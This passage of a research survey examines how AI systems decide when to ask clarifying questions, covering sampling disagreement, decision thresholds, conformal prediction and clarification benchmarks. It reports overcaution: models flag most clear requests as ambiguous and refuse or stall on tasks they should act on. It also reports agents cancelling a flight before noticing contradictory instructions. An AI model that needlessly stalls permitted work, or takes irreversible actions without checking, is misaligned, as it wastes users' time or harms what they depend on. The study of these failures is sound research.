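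The amount of disagreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled ten programs from GPT-4.1 mini for each of 378 short programming tasks. On 15.1% of the tasks, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 10.3% at a temperature of 1.0. The tasks were the same, so the extra disagreement came from the temperature.

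### ClarifyGPT and the unsorted list

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to programming, where a computer can run two answers to check whether they differ. The system has four stages.

1. A language model writes some test inputs for the requested program. The system makes many more by changing them slightly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
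2. The model writes several programs for the request. The system runs them all on the test inputs and groups the programs whose outputs are identical.
3. If there is only one group, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise it shows the model one program from each group and prompts it to work out what is unclear and write questions about it.
4. The system adds the questions and the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

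One test problem was "write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Suppose three of five sampled programs sort in ascending order and two in descending order.

| Test input | Output of programs 1–3 | Output of programs 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 1] |
| [5, 5] | [5, 5] | [5, 5] |
| [ ] | [ ] | [ ] |

Of the three inputs, only the list [3, 1, 2] splits the programs into two groups, so a system that tried only the other two would treat the request as clear. ClarifyGPT asked whether the order should be ascending or descending. ChatGPT on its own sorted in descending order, which failed the problem's tests. Another tool, GPT-Engineer, asks questions about every request. It asked five about this one, including which programming language to use, although the request came with a line of Python.

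When ten people answered its clarifying questions, ClarifyGPT raised the share of problems that GPT-4 solved on the first attempt from 71.0% to 80.8%. It flagged 140 of the 427 problems as unclear. When a language model answered instead, ClarifyGPT solved 78.7% and GPT-Engineer, which asks about every problem, solved 73.8%, so asking selectively worked better.

These were strong results in 2023, but they do not show that the 140 flagged problems were unclear, because nobody checked. Programs can also differ because one of them has a bug. The people answering the questions could see test cases with the expected outputs, which a real user would not have, so they might have given a useful hint even when a bug had prompted the question.

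### Clear and ambiguous versions of the same task

Testing whether disagreement tracks ambiguity requires clear and unclear versions of the same task. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with both, called Orchid, in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. They took 1,304 clearly described tasks from two collections, HumanEval and BigCodeBench, and used a language model to write four ambiguous versions of each. Experts checked 1,312 of the 5,216 versions. One ambiguous version describes a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], it could return [1, 3, 5] or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

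Each model wrote five programs for each description. The conflict rate is the percentage of pairs of programs whose results differ on at least one test. The table gives this rate for the tasks whose ambiguous versions the experts checked.

| Model | HumanEval, clear | HumanEval, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, clear | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 24.0 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 47.6 |
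| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 22.1 | 16.9 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| All five pooled | 30.6 | 36.5 | 51.0 | 57.3 |

For the individual models, ambiguity raised the conflict rate in nine of the ten comparisons. The tasks and tests stayed the same and only the wording changed, so this is good evidence that disagreement between programs carries some information about whether a request is unclear.

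The evidence that a system could use the conflict rate to decide when to ask for clarification is much weaker. DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same rate on clear BigCodeBench tasks (17.1%) as on ambiguous HumanEval tasks (17.5%), so a threshold that works for one collection would fail on the other. CodeLlama solved only 6% of the clear BigCodeBench tasks at the first attempt, and its programs conflicted about half the time whether or not the request was clear. The conflict rates are also averages over many tasks, and Yang and colleagues did not test how well the rate separates individual clear requests from ambiguous ones.

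Pooling programs from five different models made disagreement a weaker sign of an unclear request. Ambiguity doubled GPT-4's own conflict rate on HumanEval tasks but raised the pooled rate by only about a fifth. The models differ in skill and tendencies, so their programs often conflict even when the request is clear.

GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench also hint at missed ambiguities. Its first-attempt success rate fell by about 29 percentage points on the ambiguous versions, but its conflict rate rose by only 9 points. It may often have written the same wrong program five times. But the drop in success was nearly identical for all four kinds of ambiguity, and no other model lost much more than 10 points, so something besides ambiguity may have caused part of GPT-4's drop.

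### When every program makes the same mistake

Richter and Papadakis studied missed ambiguities directly. One task in MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems, is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's samples all returned the largest number of either kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. Because the samples agreed, ClarifyGPT's check would not have prompted a clarifying question.

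To measure how often this happens, they sampled programs from three models for MBPP tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Inconsistency between programs rose to an average of 2.79 times its level on the original tasks. But all ten sampled programs still behaved alike on 50% to 73% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration.

Agreement does no harm if the programs happen to do what the user wanted. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental semantic collapse when all the programs behave alike and all are wrong. This happened on 10% to 11% of the original MBPP tasks and on 23% to 55% of the altered ones.

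They then simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogues with GPT-4.1 mini. Another language model, which had been told the correct behaviour, played the user. The table gives the results as percentages of tasks. LiveCodeBench contains competition problems.

| Altered benchmark | Correct without questions | Correct after the dialogue | Correct on the original tasks | Wrong, with no question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
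| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 23.0 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 32.3 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 75.8 | 49.7 |
| HumanEval | 71.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |

On HumanEval, the questions recovered most of the performance lost to missing information. Its task descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which already make up for some of the gaps. On MBPP, the questions recovered roughly 40% of the loss on the ambiguous and incomplete versions, and almost none on the contradictory version.

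The last column overstates the number of missed ambiguities, because a model can also be consistently wrong about a clear task. On LiveCodeBench, the models were consistently wrong roughly as often on the original problems as on the altered ones, so problem difficulty explains those errors better than unclear wording does. On MBPP, the rate was sharply higher on the altered problems, which is much stronger evidence that the models missed ambiguities.

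Asking a question did not guarantee the right program either. On the ambiguous version of MBPP, 48.7% of tasks ended with a wrong program, made up of 23.0% in which the system asked nothing and 25.7% in which it asked at least once. Richter and Papadakis attribute some of these failures to how the system finds its questions. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the system asks about empty lists but not about the more serious misreading they share.

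More samples help only if the model sometimes writes a program that follows another reading. If it does so with probability p, the chance that k samples all miss that reading is

(1 − p)^k.

With ten samples, the system has about a 35% chance of missing a reading of the request that appears in 10% of answers, and about a 90% chance of missing one that appears in 1%. To have a 95% chance of catching the 1% reading, it needs about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost $391, compared with $13 for ten.

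Often none of the samples followed the intended reading. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 25 programs for each task, at least one was correct on 85% of the original MBPP tasks but only 52% of the ambiguous ones.

The choice of test inputs can also hide an ambiguity. Most of these experiments used the benchmarks' own inputs, but a working system has to generate its own. When Richter and Papadakis used inputs written by a language model, consistent mistakes became up to 14% more common on the altered MBPP and HumanEval tasks, but about half as common on LiveCodeBench.

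### Building the disagreement on purpose

Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, objects that ClarifyGPT relies on its samples happening to differ. The alternative is to name a possible gap in the request first and then write two programs that differ on it.

1. A language model lists the points that the request leaves open.
2. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs that resolve it differently, along with an input that should tell them apart.
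3. The system runs both programs on that input and rejects the input if the results are the same.
4. The user sees the input and the two results, and picks one.

For example, a user might ask for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius without specifying how to handle a negative radius. One program reports an error for −2 and another returns −33.51, so asking the user what should happen for −2 would show which program they want. Asking about 3.5 wouldn't help, because both programs return the same result.

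Running the programs matters because a model can correctly identify an ambiguity in a request and then suggest a test input that doesn't expose it. One request, for a function that returns the smallest number in a list, didn't specify whether the function could also reorder the list. A model proposed [3, 1, 2] as a test, but the function returns 1 either way, so the test also has to check the list afterwards.

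Mitsui tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 40 tasks, each with one planted gap. On 37 tasks, each model produced an input that separated the two readings of the gap. The counts fell to 34 and 36 after Mitsui excluded inputs that broke the study's comparison rules or exposed some other difference. Listing the gaps and suggesting inputs, without building the pairs of programs, had already worked on 31 tasks for one model and 36 for the other, so building the programs helped one model much more.

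These results are much better than the sampling figures for MBPP, but the two studies used different tasks and models, and Mitsui did not run ClarifyGPT on the 40 tasks. When sampled programs differ even though the model was not told to vary them, that is some evidence that the request can be read in several ways. Disagreement among Mitsui's programs is not the same kind of evidence, because the system told the model to make them differ, much as DivDis and D-BAT train classifiers to disagree. Only 37% to 40% of the gaps that passed the check concerned the planted gap. Others may have been real gaps too, but some were probably choices that no user would care about. Every task contained a gap, so the experiment does not show how many questions the method would produce for a clear request.

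### Changing the question instead of the model

Most requests do not ask for a program, so the system cannot run the answer to determine what it means. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for ordinary questions. It keeps one model fixed and varies the reading of the question. A clarifying model writes several more specific versions of the question. The main model then answers each version several times, and the system groups answers that mean the same thing. If the answers change between versions, the method attributes the change to ambiguity in the question.

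The mathematics splits the total doubt about the answer into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)],

where x is the question, C is a clarification and Y is the answer. H is entropy and I is mutual information, here the amount that the choice of clarification reveals about the answer. The last term is the average doubt that remains once the question is clear.

If a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* and is equally likely to mean the 1967 or the 2016 film, the formula gives these values in bits.

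| What the model answers | Total doubt | Doubt from the question | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right actor for each film | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The right actor for 1967, an even guess between two other names for 2016 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An even guess between the same two names for both films | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scarlett Johansson for both films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler method samples answers to the original question and measures only the total uncertainty. Researchers call this answer entropy, or semantic entropy when they first group answers with the same meaning. The entropy would be 1 bit in both the first and third rows, although a clarifying question would help only in the first.

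The last row shows a case the method misses. The clarifying model has found both films, but the main model gives the same name for each, so the score is zero and the system doesn't ask for clarification. The system could avoid this by asking whenever it finds two plausible versions, even when the answers match, but it would then ask about many distinctions that don't affect the answer.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked each question as ambiguous or clear. They also created AmbigInst, a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities. Each score below is the percentage chance that a method ranks a random ambiguous item above a random clear one, so guessing would score 50.

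| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 54.9 | 66.0 |
| Prompting the model to judge the ambiguity | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| Average doubt with five different sets of example questions in the prompt | 53.6 | not tested |
| Total doubt with the same five sets | 55.4 | not tested |
| Clarification ensembling | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| Clarification ensembling with the datasets' own clarifications | 89.8 | 96.7 |

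Clarification ensembling was clearly the best automatic method. Using the dataset's own clarifications raised its score on AmbigQA by another 18 points, so finding the possible readings was a bigger obstacle than comparing the answers. According to the AmbigQA paper, many of the dataset's ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

The two rows with different example sets come closest to an ensemble of models, since each set makes the model behave slightly differently. They do not quite test the proposal, because Hou and colleagues did not report how well disagreement between versions of the prompt works by itself. One score measures the average uncertainty within each version, and the other adds the disagreement between versions to that average.

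The best score was still far from reliable. Clear AmbigQA questions had an average ambiguity of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones, so some clear questions must have looked ambiguous. Rewording a question can change the model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, and the method then counts the model's inconsistency as ambiguity in the question.

### Finding the unclear words

A single score for the whole question does not show which words need explaining. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) divide the score among the phrases that could have several meanings. They find these phrases with a language model, write possible meanings for each, and collect answers for every combination of meanings.

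The meanings of ambiguous phrases can depend on one another. In the example "The man in the suit walked into the bank", learning that the man is a robber removes some of the doubt about "the bank", because a riverbank becomes much less likely. Lee, Yoon and Lee handle this dependence with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. A phrase's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which a user might clarify the phrases.

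For two phrases, the share of the first is

φ₁ = ½ × v(1) + ½ × [v(1, 2) − v(2)],

where v is the doubt that clarifying the listed phrases removes. Consider "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" Suppose that naming the city removes 1 bit of doubt, defining "building" removes 0.2, and doing both removes 1.4. The city's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1.4 − 0.2) = 1.1 bits, and the building's is 0.3. The system should ask about the city first.

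Lee, Yoon and Lee report the best results so far at detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentence pairs. They also used the method to find incomplete statements in medical conversations. The shares always add up to the same mutual information that Hou and colleagues calculate, so dividing the total cannot by itself help detect ambiguous questions. Any gain from using that total must come from better lists of phrases and meanings.

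The number of combinations of meanings grows quickly. Three unclear phrases with three meanings each give 27 combinations, and generating ten answers to each would take 270 responses before the system asked anything.

### Simulating the user's reply

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) estimate what the user is likely to mean without looking at the final answers. In their method, intent simulation, a language model writes one clarifying question, then answers it ten times, playing the user. A second model groups replies with the same meaning, and the system computes the entropy of the groups.

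For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The simulated replies were 80% "won" and 20% "nominated", for an entropy of 0.72 bits. For the phrase "There, on the trunk", 60% of the replies meant part of a car and 40% meant a large box or suitcase, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. The system would ask about the trunk first because its entropy is higher.

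Using probabilities keeps the system from asking about unlikely readings. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it rarely does, and a system that asked each time would annoy almost everyone. However, the method depends on the first clarifying question addressing the real uncertainty. If the model asks about awards and nominations when it's unclear which singer the user meant, the simulated replies may all agree, so the system would miss the ambiguity.

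Zhang and Choi let each method pick 10% of the inputs for clarification, then calculated how much of the improvement from clarifying every input it achieved. Random selection should achieve 10%. This is a more practical measure than whether annotators call an input ambiguous. They used six combinations of task and model, covering translation, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. This table shows each method's average across the six.

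| Method for choosing inputs | Average share of the possible improvement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intent simulation | 14% | 6% to 24% |
| Answer entropy | 13% | 6% to 21% |
| Probability of the model's first answer | 7% | −1% to 14% |
| Prompting the model to say whether it needs a follow-up | 7% | 1% to 13% |

Intent simulation was therefore only slightly better than answer entropy. Both were better than random selection on average, but neither was very good. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, intent simulation scored between 0.501 and 0.628 at predicting whether clarification would help. The test also gave every method the same clarifying questions, written by a model with access to all the correct readings. A system that had to write its own questions might gain less from asking.

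These results seem less favourable than those of Hou and colleagues, but the two tests measure different things. Clarifying an ambiguous question won't help if the model already guesses the intended meaning or can't answer either version. Both studies also used models that are now very old, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, so their figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### A category of its own

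Hou and colleagues count ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty because it remains no matter how well the model learns, but Kirchhof and colleagues put it in a separate category because a follow-up question can remove it.

The two approaches use nearly the same mathematics. Kirchhof and colleagues average over the tasks a user might have in mind, while Hou and colleagues average over clarifications. Intent simulation estimates only how likely each meaning is and leaves the answers out. The two groups disagree mostly about names, but the name matters if it leads a system to treat a fixable gap as unavoidable noise.

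Even so, not every underspecified request calls for a question. In a sample that Zhang and Choi analysed, 44% of the ambiguities in factual questions arose because the question had several valid answers. One example was "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" Answering 1954, 1974 and 1990 would be quicker than asking "Which time?" A list works well for facts, but not when the system has to choose a single action.

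### Asking the model outright

A developer could skip the sampling and ask the model whether a request is unclear. This takes one response instead of dozens, and it might catch an ambiguity even when every sampled answer is based on the same interpretation.

Older models were bad at judging whether a request was unclear when prompted to do so. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, this prompted judgement was barely better than guessing on AmbigQA. In Zhang and Choi's, it did worse on average than picking inputs at random.

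Yang and colleagues found that most models called far too many requests ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of each kind of ambiguous HumanEval task, but only about half of its warnings were correct. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous tasks, these figures imply that it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. GPT-4 flagged between 68% and 85% of the ambiguous tasks and about 64% of the clear ones. A system that relied on Claude 3.5's judgement would ask about nearly every request.

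The models also had trouble explaining what was unclear. On BigCodeBench tasks with ambiguous grammar, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the requests, but in 73% it did not identify the source of the ambiguity. It offered possible interpretations or ways to clarify the request in only 17%. A warning that doesn't identify the ambiguity gives the user little to answer.

The same study measured both conflict rates and prompted judgements for five models, but it did not turn the conflict rates into yes-or-no decisions, so its results don't show which method would detect more ambiguous requests at the same false-alarm rate. Hou and colleagues' results favour comparing answers across different readings over prompting for a judgement, but the margin is too small to establish which method works better for newer models.

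Mitsui's experiments suggest that newer models find gaps well but list too many. When Mitsui prompted a model to review the requirements of ten tasks, three times each, all 30 reviews named the planted gap. But a typical review listed seven points, and only 17% of all the points concerned that gap. When the prompt also covered the finished program and its tests, only 4 of 30 reviews named the gap. A system should therefore look for gaps before it writes the program.

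A system could combine prompting with disagreement. It could prompt a model to list possible gaps in the request, build or sample answers for each reading, and drop the gaps that never change the result. This would remove a question about the programming language when the request already contains Python, but keep one about negative radii, since the two programs differ there. Comparing the programs' outputs cannot show whether anybody will ever enter a negative radius.

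## Setting the threshold: what questions cost and when they pay

When two programs treat a negative radius differently, asking the user about it is worth their time only if the wrong program would cause them problems. How much disagreement justifies a question therefore depends on how likely the system's best guess is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much an answer would help.

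### The basic rule

Let L(a, t) be the loss from taking action a when the user meant t. A system that acts at once chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If it asks first, it can choose a different action after each possible answer r. Asking pays when

minₐ E[L(a, t)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, t) | r]] > c,

where c is the cost of asking. The left side is the expected loss from acting on the best guess, minus the loss that the system still expects once it has the answer.

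Suppose acting on the wrong reading wastes 30 minutes, a question takes 2 minutes, and the answer identifies the right reading. If the system gives its best guess an 80% chance of being right, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes. Asking takes 2 minutes, so the system should ask. At 95%, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so it should act. The break-even point is a 2/30 chance of error, or about 6.7%.

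A question is worth asking at a lower chance of error when the stakes are higher. If a mistake would destroy 50 hours of work, the system should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds about 0.07%. If it can show a draft that takes 5 minutes to correct, it should ask only when the chance exceeds 40%.

The second term of the rule keeps the system from asking about noise. In the drop test, a blue square survives half the time, so any prediction has an even chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 15 minutes. The user's answer wouldn't reduce that loss. To apply the rule, though, the system has to estimate how much an answer would help, and a measure of disagreement doesn't provide that estimate.

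Answers can also be wrong. At 80/20 odds, if the user picks the wrong option 10% of the time, asking reduces the expected loss from 6 minutes to 3, which still justifies the 2 minutes the question takes. If the user is wrong 15% of the time, asking saves only 1.5 minutes, so the system should act on its guess.

### A share of models is not a probability

The share of models that dissent depends on which models the developer happened to produce, or on the temperature if the samples come from one language model, so 20% dissent does not mean a 20% chance of error. For example, if ten networks all sort by colour, none of them dissents, even if the user is just as likely to want shape.

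A developer can convert the share of dissent into a probability of error by checking past requests whose meaning later became clear. Suppose the models split 80/20 on 200 such requests, and the majority's reading was wrong on 10 of them. A 20% share of dissent then means a 5% chance of error, and at the prices above the system should act without asking. If the majority was wrong on 60, the chance of error is 30% and the system should ask. The developer has to repeat the check after changing the models, the sampling settings or the kind of request.

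Such a check may show that some questions are worth asking even when every model agrees. Richter and Papadakis found shared mistakes on at least 23% of the altered MBPP tasks, well above the 6.7% break-even point, although unclear wording did not cause all the mistakes.

### When most requests are clear

A detector that looks accurate can still lead an AI to ask mostly needless questions if unclear requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are unclear, and a detector flags 80% of the unclear ones and 20% of the clear ones. It flags 8 unclear requests and 18 clear ones, so if the AI asks about every flagged request, only 8 of its 26 questions are needed.

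Those 26 questions take 52 minutes. If each unclear request has 80/20 odds, the 8 useful questions save 6 minutes each, or 48 in total, so the detector would leave the user 4 minutes worse off. With half the false-alarm rate, it would save a net 14 minutes. If it instead caught every unclear request but kept the 20% false-alarm rate, it would save a net of only 4 minutes.

A trained system showed much the same pattern. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a language model to ask for clarification of unclear questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions in their dataset were unclear, for instance because they didn't give the year for a requested figure. The model asked for clarification on 87% of the unclear questions and 26% of the clear ones. At those rates, it would ask for clarification on about 36 of every 100 questions, and about 14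 of those requests would be needed.

The clarification requests still improved the answers. The model scored 0.80 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.58 for a version that never asked. But the score doesn't include the user's time, so we can't tell from it whether the improvement justified 22 needless questions.

### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In outline, the method works as follows for a permitted error rate ε.

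1. Collect n calibration tasks for which the correct plan is known.
2. For each task, have a language model give probabilities to several candidate plans, and record 1 minus the probability of the correct one.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it s.
4. For a new task, keep every plan with a probability of at least 1 − s.
5. Act if exactly one plan is left, and otherwise ask.

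With 99 calibration tasks and a permitted error rate of 20%, s is the 80th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps plans with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose a user asks for coffee in "a mug", and the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to using the ceramic mug and 0.40 to using the glass one. The robot keeps both plans, so it asks which mug to use. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.08, it would keep only the first plan and use the ceramic mug without asking.

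The guarantee is

P(the correct plan is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the calibration tasks and the new one carries no information. Calibrating the robot in a tidy kitchen and then using it in a cluttered one would break this assumption. The person must also choose the correct plan whenever the robot asks, or the robot may complete a smaller share of tasks than promised. In simulations and on real robots, the method reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the baselines.

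The guarantee covers tasks on average, not unclear tasks in particular. If 10% of tasks are unclear, a robot that is allowed to fail 20% of the time could guess wrong on every unclear task and still meet the guarantee. The method also ignores how serious a mistake would be unless the designer accounts for that when choosing ε. Poor probabilities can leave many plans in the set, so the robot asks needless questions even though the guarantee still holds.

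Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested conformal triggers in *AmbiK* on 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each pair made up of a clear and an unclear version of the same task. They held that a robot should ask when the missing information is a personal preference, such as which mug to use. It should usually use common sense to infer that bread goes in the toaster, or that a plate must be safe for the microwave. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which two methods asked. LofreeCP, a conformal method, relies on how often answers recur across repeated samples, so it comes closest to a threshold on disagreement.

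| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' method, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ren and colleagues' method, Llama-3-8B | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75 | 77 | 77 | 81 |

Neither method distinguished tasks that needed a question from tasks that did not. With GPT-4, LofreeCP asked slightly less often on preference tasks than on clear ones. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the lack of questions partly to overconfidence, because GPT models gave their first choice a much higher score than the alternatives. The missing hypothesis may again be a problem, because a conformal set can contain only plans that the model has proposed, and the models may not have proposed the right one.

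The same team repeated the original robot experiment with GPT-3.5 and got a 79% success rate, close to the original result. But the robot asked for help on 85% of the tasks. By their count, only 170 of the 300 tasks in that collection are ambiguous, so the robot seems to have asked a needless question on at least a quarter of the tasks.

### Training agents to ask

Instead of setting a threshold by hand, developers can reward a model for asking useful questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to write questions on behalf of customer-service agents. Its reward was

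R = (1/n) × [ln P(g | x, q, r) − ln P(g | x)],

where g is the user's true goal, written as n pieces of text, x is the conversation so far, q is the question and r is the reply. If the reply raises the typical probability of each piece from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is 0.18. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only distracts the model can earn less than zero.

A simulated user answered the model's questions. Deng and colleagues had to make this user strict, so that it revealed details only when a question was specific and relevant. If the user had been more forthcoming, the model could have earned rewards for vague questions.

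Across five different agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps, because early answers made some later steps unnecessary. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. In a separate test that varied the maximum number of questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that too many questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

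The gains were small partly because unclear instructions caused few of the failures. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without asking questions and 17.8% with them. It succeeded on only 18.0% when it had the user's full intentions from the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it further.

Information gain also differs from the saving in the basic rule. Suppose a user slightly prefers one of two file formats but would be content with either. Asking which one they prefer could provide a full bit of information while preventing almost no loss. Li, Wu and Meng came closer to measuring the saving by rewarding questions for raising the probability of the correct final answer rather than the probability of the stated goal.

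They also added a bonus for asking at the right time. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an unclear question, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It got nothing for staying silent on a clear one. If p is the probability that a question is unclear, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and staying silent earns −0.3p, so asking is better when p exceeds 1/3. The other rewards shift this threshold, but a developer who wants to discourage needless questions could raise it by increasing the penalty for them.

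### Asking too little

Recent benchmarks measure how much agents gain by asking questions before they act, and how much they fail to ask about. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed goals or requirements from programming problems, or replaced precise terms with vague ones. GPT-4o solved 9% of the unclear versions and 89% after clarification. This gain is close to the most that questions could achieve, because the clarified versions supplied all the missing information.

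When agents had to ask for themselves, they differed widely. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, on average in turn 1.5 of the conversation. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, on average in turn 2.4, because it tended to ask about one gap and wait for the reply before identifying the next. Aider-GPT5 recovered 40%, though its average turn of 1.6 was close to GPT5-Coder's. The average leaves out requirements that the agent never recovered, so an agent that stops asking early can also have a low average.

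*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used larger tasks, based on 100 real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, decided when to stop, and then wrote the software. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions allowed during coding | All requirements given |
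|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 26 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 13 | 71 |

This is some of the best evidence that asking questions can be worthwhile on realistic work. But both models stopped asking too soon to get the full benefit. Agents built on the study's nine models had, on average, obtained complete information about only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they ended the conversation. Letting the agents ask during coding made the results worse, possibly because they confused their old assumptions with the client's new answers.

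Agents also need to recognize when they should act without asking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. On average, the models were right 81% of the time when they should have acted and 59% of the time when they should have refused or asked. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always asked would get no pairs right. The test counts refusals and clarifying questions together, so it doesn't show how often the models asked a useful question.

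The basic rule implies that an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would be hard to undo, but the models were not. They held back in their written replies on 63% of the unsuitable tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 62% of those that only involved reporting information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, by which point asking a question could no longer save the original booking.

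### Asking the right question

A system can detect that information is missing and still ask the wrong question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates the skill of choosing the right question by using problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. The model picks its question from a list. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many are left. It needs to ask how many she had at first. Asking how many she ate wouldn't help, because the problem already gives that number.

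The models chose the right question for more than 80% of the school mathematics problems but for only about 40% to 50% of the harder logic and planning problems. They often failed to find the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem, which shows that solving a problem and identifying what information it lacks are different skills. In planning, they rarely chose "not sure". These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

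A poor question takes the user's time and leaves the risk of a wrong guess unchanged. At 80/20 odds, the right question prevents an expected loss of 6 minutes. If the system finds the right question only 45% of the time, asking prevents a loss of 2.7 minutes on average, slightly more than the 2 minutes it takes. At 90/10 odds, asking prevents a loss of only about 1.4 minutes, so the system should act on its guess. Choosing better questions can therefore make asking worthwhile at lower levels of doubt.

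### Remembering the answer

An answer is worth more if the system can reuse it. At 95/5 odds, a question about one blue square takes more time than it saves. But if the same rule applies to ten separate jobs, and nobody would notice a mistake until all ten were finished, acting on the guess has an expected loss of 15 minutes, so asking one question is clearly worthwhile. If the user would catch the mistake after the first job, the expected loss is still only 1.5 minutes.

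*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding assistants can learn from earlier conversations. For example, there are two common ways to "normalize" some data, and a user may always mean the same one. The researchers gave 12 models records of five earlier sessions with the same simulated user. The share of tasks solved on the first reply rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points, and the average number of turns needed fell by 0.81.

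Some of this improvement had little to do with the particular user. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models solved on the first reply when they had no history, other users' sessions, or the same user's sessions.

| Model | No history | Other users | Same user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3 | 15.7 | 17.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7 | 34.7 | 46.7 |

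GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from strangers' sessions as from the user's own, perhaps because any solved examples encouraged it to write code immediately. GLM-5.2 gained 12 points more from the right user's history than from strangers'. When a second model first checked whether the history contained enough evidence to settle the new request, GPT-5.5's first-reply success rose to 44.3%.

The simulated users never changed their habits, so their old answers were unusually reliable. A real user may want one method today and another tomorrow. A system that remembers the old answer could then choose the wrong method without asking again, because its models would still agree.

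### What a question costs the user

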